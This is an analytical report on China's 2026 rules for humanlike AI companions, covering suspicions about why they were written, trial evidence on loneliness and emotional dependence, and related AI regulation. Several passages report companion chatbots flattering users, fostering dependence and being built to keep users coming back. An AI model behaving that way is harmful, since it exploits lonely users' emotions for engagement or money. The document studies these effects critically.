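The government openly says these policies are meant to support births. Officials who promote marriage in public would have little reason to hide the same aim in a rule about chatbots, so their not stating it is some evidence against the birth-rate explanation. But this evidence is limited, because restricting AI boyfriends is less popular than paying parents and officials may therefore be less willing to state the aim.

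### The nearest thing to an official link

No known official document presents the Measures as a way to increase marriages or births. The full text, in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, mentions neither. CGAIG cites a CAC official who described the aims in the same general terms as Article 1, and it lists emotional dependence among the risks behind the rules. The state magazine Beijing Review also gave overdependence as the reason in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*.

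The official wording closest to this claim is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, the September 2025 standards document that warned about dependence on humanlike AI. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the document also warns that AI is "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education" and so challenging the traditional social order. Readers could easily connect the two warnings because they appear in the same document.

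But the framework makes the point about childbirth separately from its warning about companions. The childbirth line concerns AI in general and follows a passage on how AI is changing industry and the tools of production. The first version of the framework, from 2024, already referred to AI changing traditional views on "employment, fertility, and education", as Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes it, while the concern about humanlike products appeared only in the second. The childbirth line was therefore not written with AI boyfriends in mind, though it does show that some officials think about AI and family life together.

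### If the aim were more babies

A rule meant to raise births should be strictest for people who might soon have children. The Measures are strictest for people under 18, who cannot legally marry in China, where the minimum age is 20 for women and 22 for men. A woman may have an AI partner from the age of 18, two years before she can marry.

The rule against dependence is just as poorly suited to raising the birth rate. It applies at every age, and according to Just Security, China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, 23 percent of the population. Protecting a 75-year-old widower from a manipulative chatbot will not lead to more births. The draft also specifically banned simulating older users' relatives, which is hard to explain as birth policy.

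The government has also been promoting AI companions. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. 董 and 汪 quote the plan's call to speed up the development of "companion-type" applications. In the official commentary that Geopolitechs summarizes, Li Qiangzhi connected this call with using AI for emotional support and building a "warmer" intelligent society. The population had already been falling for more than three years when the plan came out. If the cabinet had regarded AI companions as a threat to marriage, it would be unlikely to have asked companies to build more of them four months before the draft rules were released.

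Article 6 encourages companies to expand into childcare and companionship for the elderly. The childcare part would suit a government that wants more babies, since parents might have another child if looking after the first were easier. But that would explain why the Measures promote some AI companions, not why they restrict others.

*Otome* romance games with only scripted dialogue do not use AI to simulate a person, so they also fall outside Article 2, however much time and money players spend on them. A birth policy aimed at substitutes for husbands would have reason to cover these games too. But regulators license games under separate rules, so the games' absence from the Measures is only weak evidence against the birth-rate claim.

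Supporters of the birth-rate explanation can reply that the text matters less than who lost a partner. Women are reportedly the majority of people in AI romances in China, and every grieving user reporters interviewed was a woman or girl. But a rule written only to prevent addiction would have affected the same women, because they were the ones using the product, and it would also have covered AI girlfriends, as the Measures do.

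Lawmakers elsewhere have written similar rules without China's birth policy. *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can’t make men listen* (2026), a commentary first published by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, cites Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who noticed that parts of the Measures closely resemble a California law. Singer and Sheehan suspect this is no coincidence, since Chinese policy experts follow American regulation and often adapt what they find useful. California's legislators were responding to suicides and to harm to children. Chinese officials could have borrowed the wording for another purpose, but the resemblance means those provisions can be explained without the birth rate.

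Someone involved in drafting the rules may still have been glad that they might encourage marriage. The National Development and Reform Commission, one of the five signatories, works on population strategy as well as economic planning. But the National Health Commission, which leads on birth policy, did not sign, and neither did the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers marriages. If births mattered to the drafters at all, they were probably a minor consideration.

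### Pre-emptive rules and psychological risk

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fu that the government had a strong incentive to tighten the rules, especially given the psychological risks seen in the United States. She doubts that the Measures will slow the business much, because companies are already working on alternatives. Yolanda Ma, a fellow at the British-based nonprofit ERA, said China has a tradition of paternalistic rules meant to prevent problems before they grow, and cited the American suicides as an example of what regulators wanted to avoid. She sees the Measures as an attempt to balance the interests of companies, users and the guardians of minors.

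Like Sheehan, both are outside observers, and neither was reporting what officials had told her. But their explanation fits the text of the rules better. A government worried about psychological harm would be strictest with children, require help in a crisis, and remind heavy users that they are talking to a machine, but it would still let a calm adult have an AI boyfriend. If it also liked to act early, it would regulate before a scandal at home, using methods it had already tried on online games.

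If one account is accurate, the drafters had harm within China to worry about as well as foreign lawsuits. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* describes a teenager in China who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under the influence of its suggestive conversations. It does not name her or the product.

"Paternalism" is a weak explanation because it fits almost any restriction. A ban on AI partners for everyone under 40 would be paternalistic, and so would a rule openly meant to produce more marriages. Psychological risk is the more useful part of the explanation because it predicts particular provisions. These include the crisis calls and the rule that a service must stop when the user asks to leave, neither of which would do much to raise the birth rate.

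### Political control over private talk

The text of the rules supports the social-control claim better than the birth-rate claim. People tell an AI partner things they would not post online, and perhaps would not tell a friend. Article 12 requires them to register and give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 10 requires companies to monitor safety and keep network logs as the law demands. Article 16 bars companies from passing conversations to third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise, and Article 29 requires them to cooperate with inspections. The police ministry co-signed the rules. Together, these rules leave companies holding records of users' private thoughts linked to their identities, and Chinese police can demand those records.

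The political content rules also grew longer between the draft and the final text. In Geopolitechs' translation, the draft prohibited content that endangered national security or ethnic unity, harmed the country's honor, or spread rumors. The final Article 8 adds bans on, among other things, inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, violating socialist core values, stirring up antagonism between groups, and "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that deny or belittle its achievements. If a woman asks her AI boyfriend why her great-grandparents went hungry around 1960, the chatbot may comfort her, but the company has a legal reason to keep its answer vague about who was to blame.

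The ban on stirring up group antagonism could connect the suspicion about the birth rate with the one about social control, because a regulator might apply it to a character who keeps telling women that men are useless and marriage is a trap. The Measures don't define "group antagonism", and no such case is known.

But most of this control already existed. Singer and Sheehan note that the 2023 rules on generative AI required chatbots to uphold socialist core values, and that a standards body later specified how companies should test their models for illegal content. In March 2026, four months before the Measures took effect, The Star reported that companions sometimes changed the subject, or the chat was interrupted by a notice that a message had been blocked. Chinese phone numbers are tied to their owners' identities, so registering with one already identified a user. The emergency contact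 is new, and gives the company the name of someone close to the user.

The final rules dropped the draft's duties to assess users' emotions, put a human operator into conversations about suicide and report major safety risks. Officials would probably have kept these duties if their main aim had been to learn what people told their companions. Dropping them suited the companies and also reduced how much other people would learn about a user's private life.

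The shutdowns also do not look like a way to monitor more of what people say, and removing a custom character does very little to help anyone police opinion. A woman who can no longer talk to one on Doubao can still tell the app's ordinary assistant about her boss, her mother or the government. That assistant is subject to the same political limits as before July 15.

Article 8 of the Measures explicitly extends censorship to AI companions, but there is only weak evidence that this was the reason for writing them. Chinese internet rules routinely list forbidden political content, whether they deal with search results or fake videos, and the unusual parts of the Measures are about dependence.

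### Control of another kind

Critics have a better argument if "social control" means shaping how people live as well as what they say. Article 10 forbids a company to make replacing social contact a goal of its service, even for adults who want that. *Beijing Is Watching Your Chatbot Girlfriend*, from digitaldoppelganger's personal newsletter, argues that Beijing accepts companion AI unless it creates dependence, distorts reality or undermines the family unit. The reference to the family unit is the commentator's own interpretation. Article 8 protects a user's real relationships in general, so a quarrel with a flatmate could count as much as a broken engagement.

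In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan (2026) makes a similar comparison from inside China, between the draft and the laws of New York and California, and approves of what she finds. In her account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets adults decide how close they get to it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable, places the risk within their social relationships, and expects companies to build social values into the product.

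Xin's account comes closer to the Measures than either popular suspicion does. The drafters did take a position on how adults should live, because they held that a machine should add to human relationships and not replace them. A liberal critic can reasonably object to that even if the CAC never considered the birth rate. A supporter can reply that the rule restrains companies that profit from loneliness, and that an adult who prefers her AI husband to everyone she knows breaks no law.

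### Would it produce any babies?

The Measures could affect births regardless of their purpose, but the effect is likely to be tiny. Suppose the shutdowns ended a million relationships, which is plausible but only a guess, and all the users were women. If one in a hundred of them had a baby within a year that she would not otherwise have had, that would add 10,000 births, or about 0.13 percent of the 2025 total. This estimate is generous, because some of the women already had human partners and any adult could look for another AI boyfriend on Maoxiang the same evening.

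Many of them may also not have been choosing between an AI boyfriend and a husband. I2SC's *AI Girlfriend or AI Boyfriend?* (2025) notes that women significantly outnumber men among highly educated, single adults in Chinese cities, who are the most likely users of these products. Mercury Lu, a 24-year-old games worker in Shanghai, told the newspaper that she had neither the time nor the energy to date. Losing her companion would not give her more time off work. The CNA commentary blames the unequal burden of housework and motherhood, and suggests that single Chinese men become better listeners. Shen thinks regulating AI treats only a symptom, because lonely women in big cities will still be lonely.

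Birth figures will not settle the argument soon. Babies conceived the night Doubao closed its characters would be born around April 2027, and the official 2027 birth count is due in January 2028. Subsidies, the job market and the number of women in their twenties will also have changed by then, so an effect of 10,000 births would be impossible to distinguish from the effects of those changes.

Suspicion can spread even if the rules have no such effect. Fu found that many people in China shared Song's view, but nobody has published a survey showing how many. The long history of birth limits makes their suspicion understandable, but it is evidence of how they see the government, not of what the drafters wanted. Records of the drafters' discussions or ministries' comments on the draft could show whether anyone raised marriage or births, but the government has not published them.

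## Whether losing a companion eases or deepens loneliness

Supporters of the Measures expect people who rely less on AI companions to seek out one another again, while critics fear that the loneliest users will have nobody else. Clinicians have supported both views, but they have mostly discussed patients who rely heavily on AI rather than the people who lost companions in July 2026.

### A companion who never disappoints

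Chen Kehan, a therapist in Beijing with 20 years of experience, worries about what constant agreement does to people. In Sixth Tone's *We Need to Talk About AI*, she recalls a man who rented a flat near her clinic just for therapy. He had an almost sacred image of her, and was disappointed when he arrived early one day and found her haggling with a curtain installer. They spent a long time that day talking through his disappointment and resentment. Chen realized that their real relationship sustained him, rather than the idea of a flawless savior.

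A user who talks only to an AI boyfriend gets no practice at being let down by someone and carrying on with the relationship. Chen thinks talking to AI can leave vulnerable people more isolated, because it goes along with destructive habits that a therapist would challenge. One of her clients said she had improved after six months of talking to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, but she was still deeply withdrawn in person, and the sessions ended after five or six visits. Her case can't show that DeepSeek kept her withdrawn, because withdrawn people have more reason to prefer a chatbot in the first place.

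After the closures, Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a similar argument about romance. He told Sixth Tone that people who hear exactly what they want to hear may become unable to accept that the real world is different, and will end up lonelier. Sun Hongyan, who led the survey of schoolchildren, calls this an "emotional cocoon" (quoted in 闫, 2026, *Heart meets bot*). She says it can also trap adults, even those who know that AI is a tool.

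Yan also interviewed Li Huan, a marketing consultant in Beijing who chats with a voice assistant for about an hour after work because he has no energy left for people. The assistant is replacing human contact if he would otherwise spend that hour calling a friend, but probably not if he would spend it watching television.

Even detailed individual cases are hard to interpret. Xiao Yun (a pseudonym), a woman in her thirties with severe depression, told Sixth Tone that Doubao's assistant praised her relentlessly and blamed her husband for every argument, which is the behavior Chen warns about. But Xiao now cooks and buys new clothes, her doctor reduced her medication in May, and she still shares her diary with AI. Doubao may have helped her, slowed her recovery or made no difference.

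### Users with nobody else

Amy Sutton, a British therapist, commented on the Chinese rules in TechRadar's *‘No wonder people are turning to it’* in August 2026. She said that banning apps that relieve loneliness "may just push the issue elsewhere". She thinks AI fills a vital gap for people whom others have repeatedly failed or who can't get suitable human services, and that it may also let them practice being vulnerable before they risk it with a person.

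Sutton wants more regulation. She objects that most AI tools are designed to keep users coming back and don't help those who could move on. Chen Kehan largely agrees with her on that point, but they disagree more about whether a chatbot can help people form relationships with each other. Sutton attributes loneliness partly to the closing of pubs and youth clubs, but her account is mainly about Britain and may fit Chengdu less well.

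Some Chinese users describe the gap she describes from their own experience. A woman in Hebei province, surnamed Wang, told Sixth Tone that she had few friends at school and that her Doubao character acted as her psychologist late at night. After the closure, her life gradually became boring. Song Wenxin, who was not very attached to AI herself, told Fu that not everyone has enough support in real life. Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, mentions a woman who said that other people called her melodramatic when she complained about her misfortunes, and that only AI listened. (Zhang is a reporter, not the student of the same name who has two AI boyfriends.) Zhang wants policymakers to support people who seek comfort this way.

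The experience of the woman who modeled a character on her ex-boyfriend supports both sides. She told Sixth Tone that her chatting had become an addiction and made her cling harder to the past, which gives critics of companions a clear example. But losing the character did not end the habit, since she then paid for another copy of him.

Her case suggests that the two sides are partly answering different questions, one about whether companions make people less lonely and the other about whether depending on one does harm. The closures raised a third question, whether suddenly taking a companion away does any good. Even if dependence is harmful, ending it abruptly may not help. A companion is not a drug, but the same distinction applies to sedatives, which doctors often reduce gradually even when long-term use is bad for the patient, because stopping overnight can be worse.

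### Better evenings, the same month

There is fairly good evidence that talking with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely at the time. Just Security cites research finding that even brief exchanges help, especially among the most isolated older adults. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by De Freitas and colleagues among the studies that found benefits such as reduced loneliness. Fudan University, in a report for the 2026 World AI Conference, accepts that companions have considerable potential to ease loneliness but warns of risks to mental health.

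A person can feel less lonely after each chat with an AI companion and still be as lonely, or lonelier, after a month. For example, suppose a woman rates her loneliness from 0 to 10 before and after she talks to her AI boyfriend, every evening for 28 days. Her rating could fall during every chat while her ratings before the chats stay the same or rise over the month.

| | Before the first chat | After the first chat | Before the last chat | After the last chat |
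|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else in her life changes | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| She gives up weekly dinners with a colleague | 6 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

In both rows, every chat makes the woman one point less lonely, so a researcher who measured only before and after each chat would record 28 successes. In the first row, the relief wears off by the next evening, and she ends the month where she began. In the second, she is lonelier after the last chat than she was before the first, because the chats replaced something that had helped her more. A third woman might gain confidence from the chats and accept an invitation, and her loneliness score before each chat would then fall.

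Researchers can distinguish between these women only by measuring their loneliness at times weeks apart. They also need a comparison group, because people's loneliness changes with the seasons, their jobs and their love lives whether or not they talk to a chatbot.

### What the month-long trials found

Three randomized trials measured loneliness over several weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from MIT and OpenAI, varied how people talked to ChatGPT and what they discussed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes several researchers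 from the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a chatbot was steered toward befriending people.

| Trial | People | Daily task | Length | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, of whom 155 finished | At least 10 minutes | 21 days | Replika or word games such as Wordle |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes | 28 days | Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice; personal, impersonal or free topics |
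| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 5 to 10 minutes on weekdays | 4 weeks | Five levels of warmth; emotional or political topics; with or without memory |

Only Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned some people to use no chatbot, so their study is the most direct test of whether a companion helps. The Replika users and the people assigned to play word games instead did not differ significantly on a standard 20-question loneliness scale or an 18-question scale of social health, which covers such things as whether people feel they belong in their community.

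With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of nearly half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). It could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. The only clear difference was in how much people wanted company or support. On a five-point scale, Replika users averaged 1.95 after a week and the others 1.46. A similar gap remained after two weeks but was gone by the end. The chats may have made people want more company, or they may have left people unsatisfied.

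People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had done more good for their relationships with family and friends, but their scores for social health did not follow the same pattern. Many users who lost companions in China said the companions had improved their lives. This result is a reason to be cautious about such testimony, though a questionnaire can also miss changes that matter to someone.

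Fang and colleagues found that loneliness, measured from 1 to 4, and socializing, measured from 0 to 5, both fell slightly over the four weeks, with regression coefficients of 0.02. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the team could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause. Its comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. At average levels of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people given personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. These coefficients were also tiny, at 0.03 or 0.04, and the advantage of voice faded among people who talked for longer each day.

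Kirk and colleagues had more participants, so they could look for smaller effects. They changed the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in users. After a month, the warmer versions had made no measurable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being). For social health, which combined loneliness with social ties, the estimated gain was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.10, which would still be small.

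The trial also reproduces the first row of the worked example. People felt about 2.5 points out of 100 better right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one. This advantage shrank over the weeks and never led to better health scores. After a month, people who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who debated government policy. A second group of 1,506 people chatted only once, and a month later their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed emotional subjects every weekday. The researchers did not randomly assign people between these two groups, but the comparison suggests that the emotional chats neither helped nor harmed most people.

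On average, then, a few minutes a day with a friendly chatbot does little to ease or deepen loneliness. This weakens the case of companies that sell companions as a cure, and of anyone who claims that ordinary use makes people lonely.

The trials are weaker evidence about the people who lost companions in July. Most of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used a companion app, and they chatted for an average of 5.3 minutes a day. Li, the postgraduate in Kunming who lost Scaramouche, had talked to him for more than five hours a day, over 50 times as long. She also chose his character, while the trials paid or assigned people to chat with a chatbot they might not have picked. The average effect could also be small even if a few isolated people benefited greatly. None of the three trials used a Chinese companion app, so Xingye or Maoxiang might have different effects.

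### Which came first?

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after controlling for their starting scores. The coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, -0.05 for socializing and 0.10 for emotional dependence. The team measured emotional dependence by asking about distress at being separated from the chatbot and feelings of needing it.

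But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, and their averages ranged from 1 minute a day to nearly 28. Three people could each talk for 25 minutes a day and score 3 out of 4 for loneliness, but for different reasons. One started talking to the chatbot because his best friend had moved away. Another enjoyed it so much that she stopped going to badminton and then missed her friends there. The third works nights, which ended his social life and left him awake when only a chatbot was available. The researchers would record the same two numbers for all three, even though the chatbot caused loneliness only in the badminton player.

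Adjusting for participants' loneliness at the start of a trial accounts for a man whose friend left before it began, but not for one whose friend left in the second week. To settle the matter, researchers would also have to assign how long people talk, for example by asking half of the participants to talk for five minutes a day and the other half for an hour.

A longer study has some of the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Because these people had chosen a companion app, they were more like Doubao's users than most trial participants were. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. However, heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavily engaged at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

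Zhang's team thinks the companions displaced human company. People whose engagement was one standard deviation more intense than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others was associated with well-being 0.14 or 0.15 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the loss in well-being, about 0.025 standard deviations. Even if chatbot use caused all of it, this is a very small effect for the typical user.

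The chatbot may not have caused all of this. The researchers measured time with people only at the second survey, at the same time as the engagement and well-being it was supposed to link. Someone who lost a job that spring might have seen fewer people, felt worse and talked to a character more. The well-being scale also covers social well-being, so it was almost certain to correlate somewhat with seeing people. Still, the results are consistent with Li Zhengxin being right about some users, and a year is long enough for habits to change, while three weeks may be too short.

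### Does dependence do harm?

The Measures define emotional dependence as harmful, but researchers can test whether companions produce strong attachment without giving people much in return. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this. Each week they asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Users of the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale, and this sadness grew over the month. Over the same period, they found the chats less engaging and felt less understood.

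About 23 percent of the participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person will develop this pattern. If they also talk to it about emotional subjects, as companion users do, the estimate is one in 11. People became most attached to a moderately warm version, because the warmest put some of them off.

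This is the best experimental support for the rule against fostering dependence, because the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and saw attachment rise with it. But wanting the chatbot more while enjoying it less is at most an early sign of dependence, and people in the warm groups were no worse off at the end of the month.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that when Guingrich and Graziano contacted participants four weeks after their trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Most people can evidently use a companion for three weeks and stop, but this is weaker evidence about the minority who get attached. Xu Gaoyang, a psychotherapist at Beijing Anding Hospital, is seeing more adolescents who rely too heavily on AI, according to 闫. One 15-year-old patient there kept mentioning a friend she couldn't live without, and her therapist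 had to question her persistently before learning that the friend was a chatbot.

### Does sudden removal help?

None of these trials tested the effect of losing a companion. The researchers gave people chatbots and watched what happened, which is nearly the opposite of taking a companion away from someone who has had one for two years.

The end of Kirk and colleagues' trial was the closest they came to studying the loss of a companion. Sadness about ending conversations rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers then offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time, and 44 percent accepted. Their odds of accepting were about twice those of people who had chatted only once. If four weeks of short chats can have this effect on ordinary adults, the grief of users who lost a partner of two years is not surprising. But the goodbyes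 can't show whether people were lonelier a month later.

Zhang and colleagues' results do not establish that people who lose a companion will get their social lives back, since that would require the process to run in reverse. Someone who had only been skipping a few dinners could go back to them the following week, but a woman who stopped seeing her friends two years ago cannot count on them to answer the phone on the night Doubao closes her character. Many users instead moved to another companion app, which changed whom they talked to but not how much time they spent with people.

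The same study included 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI, but their results don't test how losing a companion affects loneliness, because they chose to leave. Heavy users were also less likely to be among them.

ByteDance could have tested whether losing a companion eases or deepens loneliness by closing characters on July 15 for a randomly chosen half of its adult users and on October 15 for the rest, and asking both groups about their loneliness and social lives in between. The Measures would have permitted this, though the company would have had to comply with them for three more months. None of these studies supports the idea that sudden removal makes people less lonely, and there is good evidence that it distresses some of them. The critics therefore have the stronger case on the closures, even if Chen Kehan and Li Zhengxin are right about how companions affect people who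 keep them.

### Gentler ways to end

Doubao gave users three months to save their old chats or move data to Maoxiang, which The Next Web called the generous version. But users could no longer talk to the original character, so they couldn't withdraw gradually by talking to it a little less each week.

Sutton complains that AI tools don't help users move on. A company might do this in the last two months by having a character keep its conversations shorter, ask about the user's plans with friends and help her decide what to save. Chen Yu, the Fudan doctoral student, wants platforms to offer ways to mourn and to move characters, and she prefers better regulation of platforms to outright bans. She told Sixth Tone that companies have to consider the emotional labor users have invested and the effect of a sudden break. Moving the character elsewhere would spare users that break, but it would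 not help those who had become too dependent on the character.

Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a company should not make the character colder so that users lose interest. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt worse afterward, compared with between 2 and 3.5 percent for the other four. The people in the coldest group had known only a cold chatbot, so someone whose affectionate partner suddenly turned formal might take it harder, as many Replika users did in 2023.

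Liu Xiaochun, the law professor who saw some value in emotional support for minors, told Xinhua that systems should remind users who confuse human and AI relationships that they are talking to a machine. She would also encourage these users to spend more time with friends and family. Such reminders may not be enough. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the text version of ChatGPT reminded people of the value of human connections in about 23 percent of its messages, more often than the voice versions did, yet the people who typed ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than those who spoke. The reminders clearly did not solve the problem, though they did not necessarily cause the worse results, since text and voice differed in many other ways.

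People with no friends or family to call would need professional help, which is in short supply. More than a million people in China hold counseling certificates, but Sixth Tone reports that only a fraction of them practice long-term. In March 2026, the National Health Commission and 24 other authorities issued a plan to improve mental health services and crisis intervention. Companies could refer departing users to such services, but including a hotline number in a closure notice would help only if the hotline had staff available to answer.

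Li Yuting (a pseudonym), a part-time therapist in Wuhan, warns colleagues against judging clients who use AI. She says a therapist can't make people's choices for them if they function well and feel their problems are resolved. She would rather teach clients how the technology works and what its limits are.

Her advice would suit someone like Wei Bo (also a pseudonym), a man in his twenties with depression. He saw a specialist, who dismissed his struggles as a symptom of being too young. At his lowest he talked to ChatGPT for up to 12 hours a day, and he has since stopped seeing doctors. He now works as a photographer, has adopted a dog and considers his experience with ChatGPT largely positive. If he lost his chatbot with 12 days' notice, he would have no doctor who knew him, so a referral would have to begin well before the closure.

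## How the Measures fit with China's other AI rules

China has no single AI law. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates a scholarly proposal for one, written by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but the proposal has no official standing. Regulators instead write a new set of rules when a particular use of AI worries them. Southern Metropolis Daily's *今起施行，拟人不替代人！* (2026) calls the Measures a new example of "small, fast, nimble" lawmaking. Latham & Watkins point out that the Measures supplement the earlier rules without replacing them, so a companion app has to comply with all of them.

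### One companion app and six sets of rules

The Hangzhou startup with AI partners for adults might rent its language model, rank its most popular characters on a front page, and let users upload recordings to give a character a particular voice. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), by lawyers at Han Kun, covers the rules it would then face.

The oldest are the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. They cover software that selects what people see, as on the startup's front page, and software that generates content. A provider has to file its algorithm with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. An AI boyfriend that talks to one woman at a time seems unlikely to do either, but a ranking seen by 120,000 people might. Article 26 of the Measures requires companion providers to file under the 2022 rules, but does not specify whether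 this test still applies.

The same rules forbid companies from using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their preferences and buying habits. This ban could matter more to companion users than the filing does. If the startup charged newcomers 4 yuan for a character's secret and its most devoted user 12 yuan, a regulator could object to the price difference without proving emotional manipulation.

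The rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. Three of the five bodies behind the Measures (the CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry) issued them, according to the official text. They cover generated text, voices, images and virtual characters. The startup has to verify users' real identities and label output that could fool people, such as a cloned voice. It also needs a separate consent step before anyone edits a person's face or voice. That person presumably has to give the consent, so a user who wants her companion to sound like her ex-boyfriend would need his permission.

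The synthetic media rules also bind "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. That partly fills a gap in the Measures, which do not make clear what the supplier of a rented model must do. The supplier may have to file its own algorithm. But the synthetic media rules mainly concern whether content is authentic, so they are little help in deciding who is responsible when a rented model makes users dependent.

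The generative AI rules of August 2023 deal with training data and output. A provider must record where its training data came from and who owns it. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must remove the content and retrain the model so that it doesn't produce such content again. A startup that uses a supplier's model can block a reply itself, but it may need the supplier's help to retrain the model.

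Since September 2025, China has also required two labels on AI output. One is visible or audible to the user, and the other is in the file's metadata, which gives the provider's name or code and a number for the content. If a user downloads a picture of her AI boyfriend and posts it online, the file still contains the hidden label, but a screenshot of the picture normally wouldn't.

The newest rules cover ethics review. Latham & Watkins dates them to March 20, 2026, and Duan and colleagues date them to April 2; these may be the signing and publication dates. Reviewers look at human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. For an emotional AI, Duan and colleagues think the main questions are whether it could damage users' mental health and whether its emotional influence could get out of control. A small company without its own reviewers can use an outside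 service center.

Some projects then need a second review by experts whom the authorities organize. One category is "human-machine fusion systems" that strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health. Duan and colleagues think humanlike AI is very likely to need this review, and specifically mention companion robots. A text chatbot fits the category less clearly, because "fusion" could refer to brain implants rather than apps.

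A company can skip the expert review if it has already completed a filing or approval that makes ethics a condition. It is unclear whether the startup's safety assessment under the Measures qualifies. Article 9 requires a system for ethics review, but the list of subjects the assessment must cover does not include ethics.

| Duty | Earlier rules | What the Measures add |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Required for services that could influence public opinion | A reference to the 2022 rules |
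| Safety assessment | Required for services that could influence public opinion | An assessment at launch and at set numbers of users, whatever the service's influence |
| Telling users about AI | Labels on generated content | An extra reminder for users who seem dependent |
| Identity | Real-name verification | Age, and a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training data | Lawful sources and records of origin | Safety checks on synthetic data, and consent for sensitive chats |
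| Minors | A minor mode that limits content and hours | No virtual partners or relatives, and guardians can block characters |
| Ethics | Review by a committee, sometimes also by outside experts | A review system inside the company |

Much of the overlap between the Measures and China's other AI rules is paperwork, so the startup could reuse many of the same documents. It could reuse far less for the duties on emotional dependence, crisis calls and letting users leave.

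Under Article 31, a companion service that involves health care or finance must also meet the requirements of the authorities in those fields. An AI husband that listens to complaints about work probably doesn't count as health care, but it probably would if the startup advertised it as a treatment for depression. Cui proposes requiring services that offer psychological counseling to state clearly that they have no professional qualifications.

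### Virtual humans, agents and robots

In April 2026 the CAC published draft rules on digital virtual humans. Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, reports that they cover virtual figures that simulate human appearance, so a companion with an animated face could fall under both the draft rules and the Measures, but a text-only companion would not. Duan and colleagues write that the Measures deal with how an AI interacts with people, while the draft rules deal with whose identity it takes on.

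The draft would require the label "digital human" to stay on screen the whole time. A company would need a person's separate consent to use sensitive personal information, such as a face, to build a virtual human, and would have to delete the virtual human if the person withdrew consent. This would create a new way to lose a companion, since a woman who had built an animated copy of her ex-boyfriend with his permission could lose it if he later changed his mind. It is hard to object to his having that right over his own face, but the consent rule does nothing to protect her. The draft also has provisions on using the likeness of the dead, which would affect people who recreate their grandparents.

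The consultation closed on May 6, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists the CAC as still processing the comments. The rules were still a draft on August 5, when the law professor Chen Bing urged the authorities to put them into effect soon (*构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, 2026).

The policy on AI agents is further along. The CAC and two other bodies issued it in May as "implementation opinions", which guide policy but, unlike the Measures, are not rules with penalties. The CAC's Q&A lists the risks as privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control. A national plan sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. In July, a standards committee opened a consultation on security requirements for how agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's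 *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Standard Practice* (2026).

The agent policy isn't aimed at characters that only talk, but one product could be both kinds of "agent". If an AI girlfriend can book a restaurant and pay for it, the agent policy is relevant to whether it had permission to spend the money, and the Measures are relevant to whether it made the user feel guilty until he agreed.

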